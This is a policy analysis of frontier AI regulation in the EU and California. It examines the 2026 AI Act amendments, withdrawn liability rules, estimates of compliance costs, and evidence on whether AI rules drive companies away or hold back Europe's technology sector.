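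California has stronger publication rules than the EU, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Europeans can read these documents too, so Californian law may provide some of the transparency that the EU's code lost. SB 53 also expressly requires regular reports on the risks of in-house use, which the EU Act may not fully cover because it excludes development before release.

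The EU's rules are stricter on paper, but their practical effect depends heavily on whether the AI Office can check what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about computing power and test results. Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the letter, had found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. California's frontier law is weaker, but by mid-November the state had already sued OpenAI under older statutes, while the Commission was still trying to establish how many incidents there had been.

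## The EU's simplification agenda after the Draghi report

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy and former head of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. The Commission then set out to simplify EU law, which led to the first amendments to the AI Act in July 2026. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by a year or more but left the duties for frontier models almost unchanged.

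### What Draghi asked for

In his report, Draghi blamed regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. He counted about 100 EU laws on the sector and objected that many set rules for companies' conduct before anyone knew whether harm would follow. He complained that the AI Act's compute threshold, for example, triggered extra duties for general-purpose models and that some leading models had already passed it. He also wanted to remove overlaps between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

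In January 2025 the European Commission published an economic plan called the Competitiveness Compass. According to the Commission's *High-level conference on competitiveness* (2025), Draghi's most pressing recommendations directly inspired 90% of the plan's flagship initiatives.

A year after the report, Draghi was less critical of the rules for models. In a Brussels speech on 16 September 2025, he said that the AI Act's first rules, including its bans on unacceptable uses, had "landed without major complications" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He also said that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities. He wanted to pause only the next stage, the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as health and critical infrastructure, "until we better understand the drawbacks". The model duties were only six weeks old and the Commission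 could not yet fine anyone for breaking them, so their smooth start was weak evidence that they cost companies little.

In the same speech, Draghi said that enforcement should rest on assessment after the fact, "judging models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". If he meant that regulators should wait for harm, this would conflict with Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks before harm occurs. He may only have meant that tests of a model's capabilities are a better guide to its risks than its training compute. He did not propose an amendment that would clarify which he meant, and his most radical demand concerned the GDPR, not the AI Act.

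### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had already dropped its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive by the time Draghi spoke. The directive would have made it easier for people to win compensation when someone's fault led an AI system to harm them. Courts could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, a court could also, under certain conditions, have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output, and the defendant could then have tried to disprove this.

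Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects a job applicant. To win a claim based on fault, she normally has to show what the provider did wrong and that this caused her rejection, which may be impossible without the software's records. The directive would have helped her get those records. If they showed that the provider had broken a relevant duty under the AI Act, the court might have presumed that the breach caused the rejection.

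In its work programme of 11 February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal had never become law, so claimants did not lose an existing right. They can still use a revised EU directive on defective products, which covers software and has similar rules on evidence. However, it mainly covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the job applicant. The withdrawn proposal set no safety duties for models, so it would have affected frontier developers mainly through the products they sold.

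The official reason for the withdrawal was a stalled negotiation. The same work programme also announced a series of omnibus laws to simplify EU legislation, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). The withdrawal therefore fitted the Commission's wider agenda, though the legislators' failure to agree would be enough to explain it.

### From a request for a pause to a new law

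In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to pause the AI Act for two years. They wanted more time to comply and further simplification of the rules, according to *Draghi Urges AI Act Pause to Assess Risks* (2025). Pausing the whole Act would have delayed the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to begin a few weeks later. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause, and those duties began on time.

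The Commission soon changed its position on high-risk systems. It opened a call for views on simplifying digital law on the day of Draghi's speech (Slaughter and May, *Can Brussels change*, 2025), so the speech cannot have prompted the call. The call closed on 14 October, and the Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November. Several business groups had asked for later dates, while campaign groups had opposed them. Niestadt reports that small companies mostly wanted guidance, support tools and simpler ways to comply, not changes to the law.

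The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. It estimated that they could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Just over half of this would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. Postponing the high-risk duties would save between €68 million and €204 million.

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final date in case they were not. The Parliament's committees rejected this as too uncertain and, on 18 March 2026, voted 101–9 for fixed dates, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, failed to agree in April but reached a deal on 7 May. The resulting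 law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties had been due to begin.

| Provision | AI Act as passed in 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Once tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
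| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | Once tools are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Banned practices | Original list | No addition | Adds sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material |
| Staff understanding of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments promote it; no general duty on companies | Companies must support it, with no set level |
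| Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk despite a sensitive use | Providers register them | No registration | Providers register them with fewer details |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Systems built on the same provider's model | Adds systems in very large platforms and search engines | Also covers companies in the same group, with detailed investigative powers |
| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | No change | Equivalent duties move to machinery law by August 2028 |

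The final law was stricter than the proposal on several points. Legislators kept a weaker version of the duty on companies to train their staff, although removing it would have provided most of the Commission's estimated savings. They also kept the registration duty and shortened the extra time for marking content. The new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, cover systems designed to produce the prohibited images and systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce them.

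Other changes loosened the Act. Fairly small companies that exceed the EU's limits for small and medium-sized firms can now use simplified documents and face lower maximum fines. More companies may process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

The postponement can also exempt some systems indefinitely. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. For example, a company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, that software would have had to comply from launch. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

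### What changed for general-purpose models

The regulation did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which define models with systemic risk and set developers' duties, or Article 101, which sets fines for developers. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the regulation did not suspend or defer those duties either. The Commission's power to fine developers took effect on schedule.

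The only direct change to the framework for models concerned codes of practice. The original Act let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The new Article 56 removes this power and requires the Commission to publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. EU legislators reasoned in the preamble that formal approval was unnecessary because following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Developers can still use an adequate code to show how they meet their duties, but the Commission has lost a possible way to strengthen a code's legal status.

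Frontier developers may notice the changes to the AI Office's powers more. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the office now generally supervises both, and national authorities can only ask it to investigate the chatbot. In such an investigation, the office can enter the company's premises in the EU, demand access to the system and make the company's promises binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make the company cooperate. National authorities still supervise some uses, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

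Central supervision could prevent 27 countries from interpreting the rules differently, but it makes enforcement depend more heavily on one office. The regulation requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but does not set a staffing level or override the normal budget process. Critics had already questioned whether the office had enough staff to supervise models, and it now has more products to supervise.

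### Why the high-risk duties moved

The European Commission openly presented the omnibus as a competitiveness measure. Its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) described the law as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, had said in November that Europe could not afford "to pay the price for failing to keep up", according to Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The Commission also refused the chief executives' request and then proposed part of it four months later, which supports the view that competitiveness was the motive.

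Companies also had a practical reason to ask for more time. The technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities and bodies that would check compliance. Companies needed the standards to turn broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, into something they could build and test. In the preamble, EU legislators wrote that starting on the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, also supported tying the dates to the availability of standards. But it opposed letting companies decide that a system was not high-risk without disclosing that decision to anyone, so it was not simply asking for weaker rules.

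Late standards explain the postponement well, but not all of the law's changes. Companies did not need technical standards to train their staff or register a system, and legislators could have reduced paperwork for slightly larger companies even if the standards had been on time. These changes fit the aim of cutting business costs better. The switch to fixed dates also weakened the link between when the duties begin and whether the standards are ready. If the standards are finished early, companies will still have until December 2027, and if they are late again, the duties will begin without them unless legislators pass another delay. CCIA's European branch had asked for these fixed dates.

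American pressure was real, but it is a less convincing explanation for the final law. On the day the Commission announced the withdrawal of the liability directive, Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The US government objected to the draft code for general-purpose models that April. In August the EU and the US promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the statement did not name the AI Act. Draghi said that people had cited Europe's dependence on the US for defence as one reason it had to accept a trade deal "largely on American terms". The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that EU officials had discussed adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration.

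US pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, but it explains much less about which provisions legislators changed. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies, would have been an obvious target for that pressure. These duties survived, and the AI Office gained more power over those companies' products. American companies do benefit from the later high-risk dates, but so do European ones, and European chief executives had publicly asked for a delay.

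### Too much deregulation or too little

Critics of the omnibus saw it as a rollback of protections the EU had only just adopted. Before the Commission published it, campaign groups and trade unions called for an immediate halt to any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the GDPR. Niestadt reports that BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, said the changes went far beyond the targeted adjustments the Commission claimed to be making. BEUC objected to the delay, the weaker training duty, the loss of registration and the wider use of sensitive data. The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply but opposed the changes to training and registration.

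These critics got the final law to keep the registration duty and a version of the training duty, but they had less success with the delay. Their complaint is strongest for job applicants, borrowers and others assessed by high-risk systems during the extra months, and for people assessed later by permanently exempt systems. It does not apply to the EU's safety duties for frontier models, which legislators kept.

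Other critics thought the proposal would change too little. Two telecoms associations wanted the high-risk duties to start a full year after the standards were ready. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called the proposal "a step forward" but said simplification alone would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It wanted governments to favour European suppliers when buying technology. Other business groups wanted to move AI requirements for regulated products into the laws for those products, but legislators did this only for machinery.

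The Commission's own figures support the view that the changes are modest. Its highest estimate of the savings is less than €1 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, and legislators then restored part of the duty that accounted for most of that sum. The estimate covers only administrative costs, so it omits any benefit from products that companies might launch sooner. Even so, savings this small are unlikely to do much to close the gap in frontier models that Draghi described. The amendments did not cut the duties on frontier models, so the savings are not evidence that cutting those duties would help.

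### Simplification plans still in progress

The Commission published the AI amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider digital package. The package's other proposals would amend the GDPR and EU laws on electronic privacy, cybersecurity and access to data, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*. One would let companies use personal data to develop AI systems if they applied safeguards and gave people an unconditional right to opt out. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that member states could still require consent, so companies could face different rules across the EU. The proposal could make it easier for frontier developers to train their models, but it would not affect their duties to test models and manage catastrophic risks.

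The Commission is also reviewing EU digital law as a whole, in what it calls a digital fitness check. According to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), the review covers the laws' combined effect, whether they support competitiveness and what "further adjustments" the Commission should propose in the second half of its term. That half begins around the middle of 2027. The review could therefore lead to changes to the duties for general-purpose models, but the Commission has not announced any.

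On 30 November 2026 von der Leyen received a plan for industrial AI from Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom the Commission had appointed as its special envoy in June. He delivered it ahead of the planned date of March 2027 because AI was advancing so quickly. Six of the plan's ten initiatives for 2030 cover sectors such as health, transport and robotics, and the other four cover the underlying technology. One aim is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15%, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026). Snabe also wants stronger European frontier models for research and cybersecurity.

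IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) lists four conditions for the plan's success: simpler rules, easier data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. According to maxvalle.it's *Intelligenza artificiale industriale* (2026), Snabe wants to simplify the rules by clarifying how the main laws apply to industrial AI and concentrating on the risks that matter. He also proposes that authorities, standards bodies and industry agree on common methods for testing models. Certification could add an outside check if independent testers carried it out, but it could weaken the Act if the EU accepted a certificate in place of existing duties. The published accounts of the plan do not mention replacing any duty in Article 55. Snabe's recommendations do not bind the Commission, which will review progress in March 2027.

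Von der Leyen spoke more about access to AI at the launch than about the cost of regulation. She mentioned the American restrictions on frontier models in June and a Chinese proposal for export controls in October, according to Teleborsa's *Von der Leyen riceve il blueprint sull'AI industriale* (2026). She warned that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others". Weaker EU rules would not give Europeans access to a model that another government had blocked.

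If more European companies built frontier models, they would have a direct reason to ask for weaker frontier rules in the AI Act, and governments that had helped pay for their computing power might be more inclined to listen. France, Germany and Italy already opposed binding duties in 2023, when most European developers were too small for the heavier ones to apply to them.

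## What the evidence says about AI rules and competitiveness

The competitiveness argument combines four claims: compliance is expensive for the companies covered, companies relocate to avoid it, they withhold or delay products, and investment and innovation fall. Each claim needs its own evidence. A company may delay a product because it doesn't know what the law allows, even if compliance is inexpensive. Another may face high compliance costs but stay because its customers and engineers are there.

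### What frontier duties cost

Testing and paperwork appear cheap compared with building a frontier model. The Future Society, a nonprofit that favoured binding duties, estimated the cost of the European Parliament's proposed duties for general-purpose models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It chose the Parliament's draft because that was the most demanding text under negotiation. The final AI Act differs from that draft.

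| Training operations | Extra internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

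The Future Society assumed that the developer of the smallest model would need five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries. It assumed their work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing power. It based the cost of outside tests on interviews and on audits in other regulated industries, and allowed for a second test in case a model failed the first.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. If a developer charged only a tenth of its hardware costs to one model, compliance would still cost about 0.6% of the investment at 10^26 operations. The estimate also assumes that companies already test their models for dangerous behaviour, and it leaves out the cost of protecting the models against theft. But training budgets are large enough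 to absorb sizeable errors. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier training programme in 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion per model in late 2027.

American estimates are also small. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). That averages 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five. The estimate includes the time spent answering the government's questions but not the time spent running the tests. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

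Industry groups said that the department had badly underestimated the work. CCIA (2024) called quarterly reports too burdensome in its comments on the proposal and asked for them once or twice a year. Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a federal review that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

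Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with the Commerce rule. Their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company. He used a similar method for an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which still included yearly audits, and got estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in later years (Rinehart 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*).

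A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, and Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic". But although he opposed the bill, even his highest figure, 2,810 hours, is small for the companies concerned. At $395 an hour, a contractor rate from his earlier article, that work would cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold in New York's amended law.

Some duties add little to what companies already do. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that developers can include the transparency report that SB 53 requires in the system cards many already publish. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged the most intensive requirements in the second draft of the EU's code of practice "(mostly) feasible for big companies" (*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code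 of Practice*).

The much larger figures in this debate usually concern other rules. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the 2021 figure of up to 17% of an AI system's cost, which applied to high-risk systems. Rinehart's totals for California's new privacy rules reach billions of dollars mainly because so many businesses are involved. The state's economists estimated that the rules on automated decisions would cost each business at most $32,810 in the first year, but up to 52,326 businesses might have to comply.

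None of the frontier estimates includes the cost of delaying a release. If testing delays a model that would earn €100 million a month, each month costs the developer about 70 times the compliance bill The Future Society calculated for a model trained with 10^26 operations. A ban on releasing a dangerous model could cost the developer most of its investment. The low estimates are therefore good evidence that companies can afford disclosure and testing, but not that a duty to hold back a model is cheap.

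### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion by overriding state AI laws. The total combines $39 billion in savings from cheaper federal contracts with $561 billion in extra tax revenue over ten years. It is by far the largest number in the American debate, but it covers all state AI laws, with no separate figure for frontier models.

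For the contracts, Wagener starts from $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services. He assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive, a figure from CCIA's own research, and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, a figure for which he offers no measurement. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3% saving, or $39 billion.

The tax calculation matters much more. Wagener takes a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and multiplies each year's extra output by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects. But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener's table compares a baseline that includes none of this gain with GDP "With Federal Preemption", which includes all of it. His calculation is therefore right only if state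 laws would otherwise wipe out AI's entire contribution to growth.

Without that assumption, the sum becomes

extra tax revenue = $561 billion × s

where s is the share of AI's economic gain that state laws would prevent. Wagener in effect sets s at 1. If state laws prevented a fifth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion, and if they prevented 2%, about $11 billion. He gives reasons why s should be above zero, such as delayed launches and legal risk, but no estimate of its size. He calls his result conservative because he used the lowest of four growth forecasts, but a lower forecast only reduces the gain that he then credits to preemption in full.

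CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), an earlier version published six months before, put the savings at up to $269 billion. Between the two versions, the savings on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, while the tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion because growth was calculated differently. Neither version measured what state laws cost. Companies do have to pay lawyers to compare different states' laws, but frontier laws affect so few developers that they can explain very little of a national slowdown in the use of AI.

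### Threats to leave California

As of early December 2026, 11 months after SB 53 took effect, there was no public record of a frontier developer leaving California or withholding a model from Californians because of the law. Representative Lofgren had predicted that companies would do one or the other, but she was referring to SB 1047, which never took effect.

Other companies have left the state. In June 2026 Texas overtook California in Fortune 500 headquarters, by 57 to 56 (Altus, 2026, *California loses Fortune 500 crown to Texas as billionaire tax threat looms*). Fox Business' *Billionaires and businesses fuel growing exodus from blue states* lists Chevron, Tesla and Public Storage among the companies that left, and attributes the wider trend to taxes, regulation and the business climate. A proposed wealth tax is another likely cause. According to heise online's *Missing Link*, Google's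 founders moved several of their private companies out of California over the proposal, including those that manage their yachts, but did not move Google itself.

The closest case to a departure is Elon Musk's xAI. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, it merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Massive Merger Has Big Texas Ripples*, 2026). In May, Musk said that xAI would no longer exist as a separate company (China Daily, 2026). But he had announced SpaceX's move to Texas in 2024, calling a Californian law on schools and children's gender identity the "final straw" (TRT World, *Elon Musk ditches California for Texas with SpaceX, X HQ shift*). The AI business also seems to have kept its main research site in Palo Alto and rented more space there in early 2026, according to the business directory Komo (*xAI offices*).

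There is better evidence that companies threatened to leave than that they left. In *State Yields on AI Laws*, Wong (2025) reported in the Los Angeles Times that California's technology companies had told politicians that year to back down from restrictive AI rules or they would leave. Activists told her that the threats appeared to have worked. One of her examples is Newsom's veto of a bill to make companion chatbots safer for children. Her report is the most direct support for the view that fear of losing companies weakened Californian AI law. However, the people who judged the threats successful opposed the result, and the chatbot bill did not specifically regulate frontier models.

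A stricter law might cause companies to leave, especially if it applied to them because of where they do their research. In January 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative covering companies that conduct substantial AI research in the state. The initiative would have created a commission that could delay some increases in their models' capabilities and, for certain violations, fine them up to 20% of their Californian revenue. Unlike SB 53, it would have given companies a legal reason to move their laboratories. The office wrote that companies might change their research or investment plans, which would affect tax revenue, but that whether this would happen "is uncertain".

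### Products withheld from Europe

European users have repeatedly received AI products late or not at all. The best-known cases mostly involve privacy or competition law.

| Product | What happened | Reason that the company gave or regulators made public | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Order from the Italian data protection authority | Privacy |
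| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide international release | Questions from the Irish data protection regulator | Privacy |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld from the EU from July 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment, with a dispute over training on Europeans' data | Mainly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Duties to make its products work with competitors' products | Competition |
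| Meta AI assistant | A launch planned for 2024 slipped to March 2025 | The Irish regulator's request to pause training on users' posts | Privacy |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Reached the EU in February 2025, almost three months after the US | No specific law named | Unclear |

All these delays began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Companies may have been preparing for those duties, and Meta's complaint was broad enough to include them. But Sora was also unavailable at first in the United Kingdom, which has no AI Act but has a privacy law much like the EU's.

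It makes little difference to users waiting for a new AI assistant in the EU which law delayed it. Opponents of EU regulation can fairly argue that the laws' effects add up, and that a company unsure about one law will be more cautious about all of them. But the distinction matters much more to legislators, because removing the duty to assess systemic risks would not have settled Apple's dispute over competition law or clarified whose posts Meta could use for training.

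Since then, most leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which they would have had little reason to do if they planned to leave the European market. In June 2026, an American export control, rather than a European rule, forced Anthropic to withdraw its frontier model Fable 5 from the public.

### Regulation and Europe's lag in technology

Draghi partly blamed regulation for Europe's lag in technology, but Anu Bradford thinks other causes matter more. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she argues that Europe would still trail the United States even if it had never passed its strict digital laws.

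Bradford gives four main explanations. The EU's market remains fragmented, so a company that expands from one country to another has to deal with different languages and national laws. Capital markets are also fragmented, and European start-ups find it harder to raise large sums as they grow. Harsh insolvency laws make failure harder on founders, which discourages risky ventures. And the United States has been much better at attracting talented immigrants, who have founded many of its leading technology companies.

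The timing supports her argument. American internet companies were far ahead of European ones before the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, applied in 2018, and the gap in frontier models opened before the AI Act imposed any duties on those models. Capital is also an obvious obstacle because training is so expensive. A compliance bill of $1 million or $2 million will not do much to hold back a European developer that has to raise $1 billion for its next model.

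However, studies of the GDPR show that regulation can do real damage even if it is not the main cause of the lag. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that investment in EU technology companies fell relative to the United States after the law took effect. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and that new app releases fell by half. These results are compatible with Bradford's argument because she explains a gap that many causes produced over decades, while the studies measure the effect of one law.

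The GDPR evidence applies only partly to frontier AI rules. Most app developers are small, and the GDPR covers almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data. Article 55 of the AI Act and SB 53 cover far fewer companies, most of them very well funded. The risk to smaller companies is greater in the EU, where the main duties apply regardless of revenue.

California's venture capital boom after SB 53 took effect and China's progress in AI are also evidence against a simple link between regulation and decline, though neither is conclusive. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an opinion article on the New York State Senate's website, argues that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has been catching up anyway. Chinese rules differ so much from American frontier laws that their effects are hard to compare, but China's progress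 still weakens the claim that regulation by itself decides which country leads.

### What pollution rules and company law can teach

For decades, economists have studied whether strict pollution rules drive industry away. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues reviewed the early research in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995) and found little evidence of large effects on trade or factory location. One reason was that compliance was a small part of most industries' costs.

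Later studies with better data did find losses. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, compared American counties that had to tighten their air pollution rules with counties that did not. Over 15 years, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of that work may have moved to other counties, so the country probably lost fewer jobs overall. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed the newer research and concluded that strict rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. The effects were small compared with other influences on where companies locate, such as transport costs and access to workers.

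A factory can move to a county with looser rules and keep selling to the same customers, but a frontier developer that moved would still have to comply with the EU's rules and SB 53. The losses Greenstone found are so a better guide to the effects of rules on laboratories and data centres than of rules on models. The finding that small costs have small effects is easier to apply to AI rules, provided the law doesn't stop a developer from releasing its product.

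Research on American company law shows what happens when companies can switch between states' laws more easily than frontier developers can escape safety laws. *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2003) found that states whose laws protected managers against takeovers kept more of their local companies, which supports the theory of a race to the bottom. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Daines, 2001) found that investors valued companies chartered in Delaware more highly, which suggests that competition had improved the law. *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian, 2004) then found that this advantage was limited to smaller companies and had vanished by the late 1990s. The studies disagree about whether competition helps shareholders, but they agree that companies and investors pay attention to legal differences.

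### Duties that no developer has had to follow

Experience with the laws now in force cannot show how stricter ones would have affected competitiveness. The law firm ZwillGen points out that SB 53 left out many of SB 1047's stricter duties. New York dropped its ban on deploying unreasonably risky models before any developer had to obey it. If legislators removed the duties companies feared most, it is unsurprising that companies stayed. Their staying doesn't prove that SB 1047 would have been harmless, and opponents can't point to any losses from it either.

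Too little time has also passed to see slow effects. A developer with thousands of employees in San Francisco will not move them within a year of a new law, but it may choose another state for its next laboratory. Researchers could detect that effect only if they knew where the company would have built without the law. Rapid growth makes the effect harder to detect, because a company can expand in California and still place a larger share of its new work elsewhere.

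Illinois's first yearly audits begin in 2028 and should provide some of the missing cost data, since developers will then have auditors' bills and records of staff time. In the EU, the Commission can already order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If it does, the developer's lost sales would give a first measure of the cost that existing estimates leave out.
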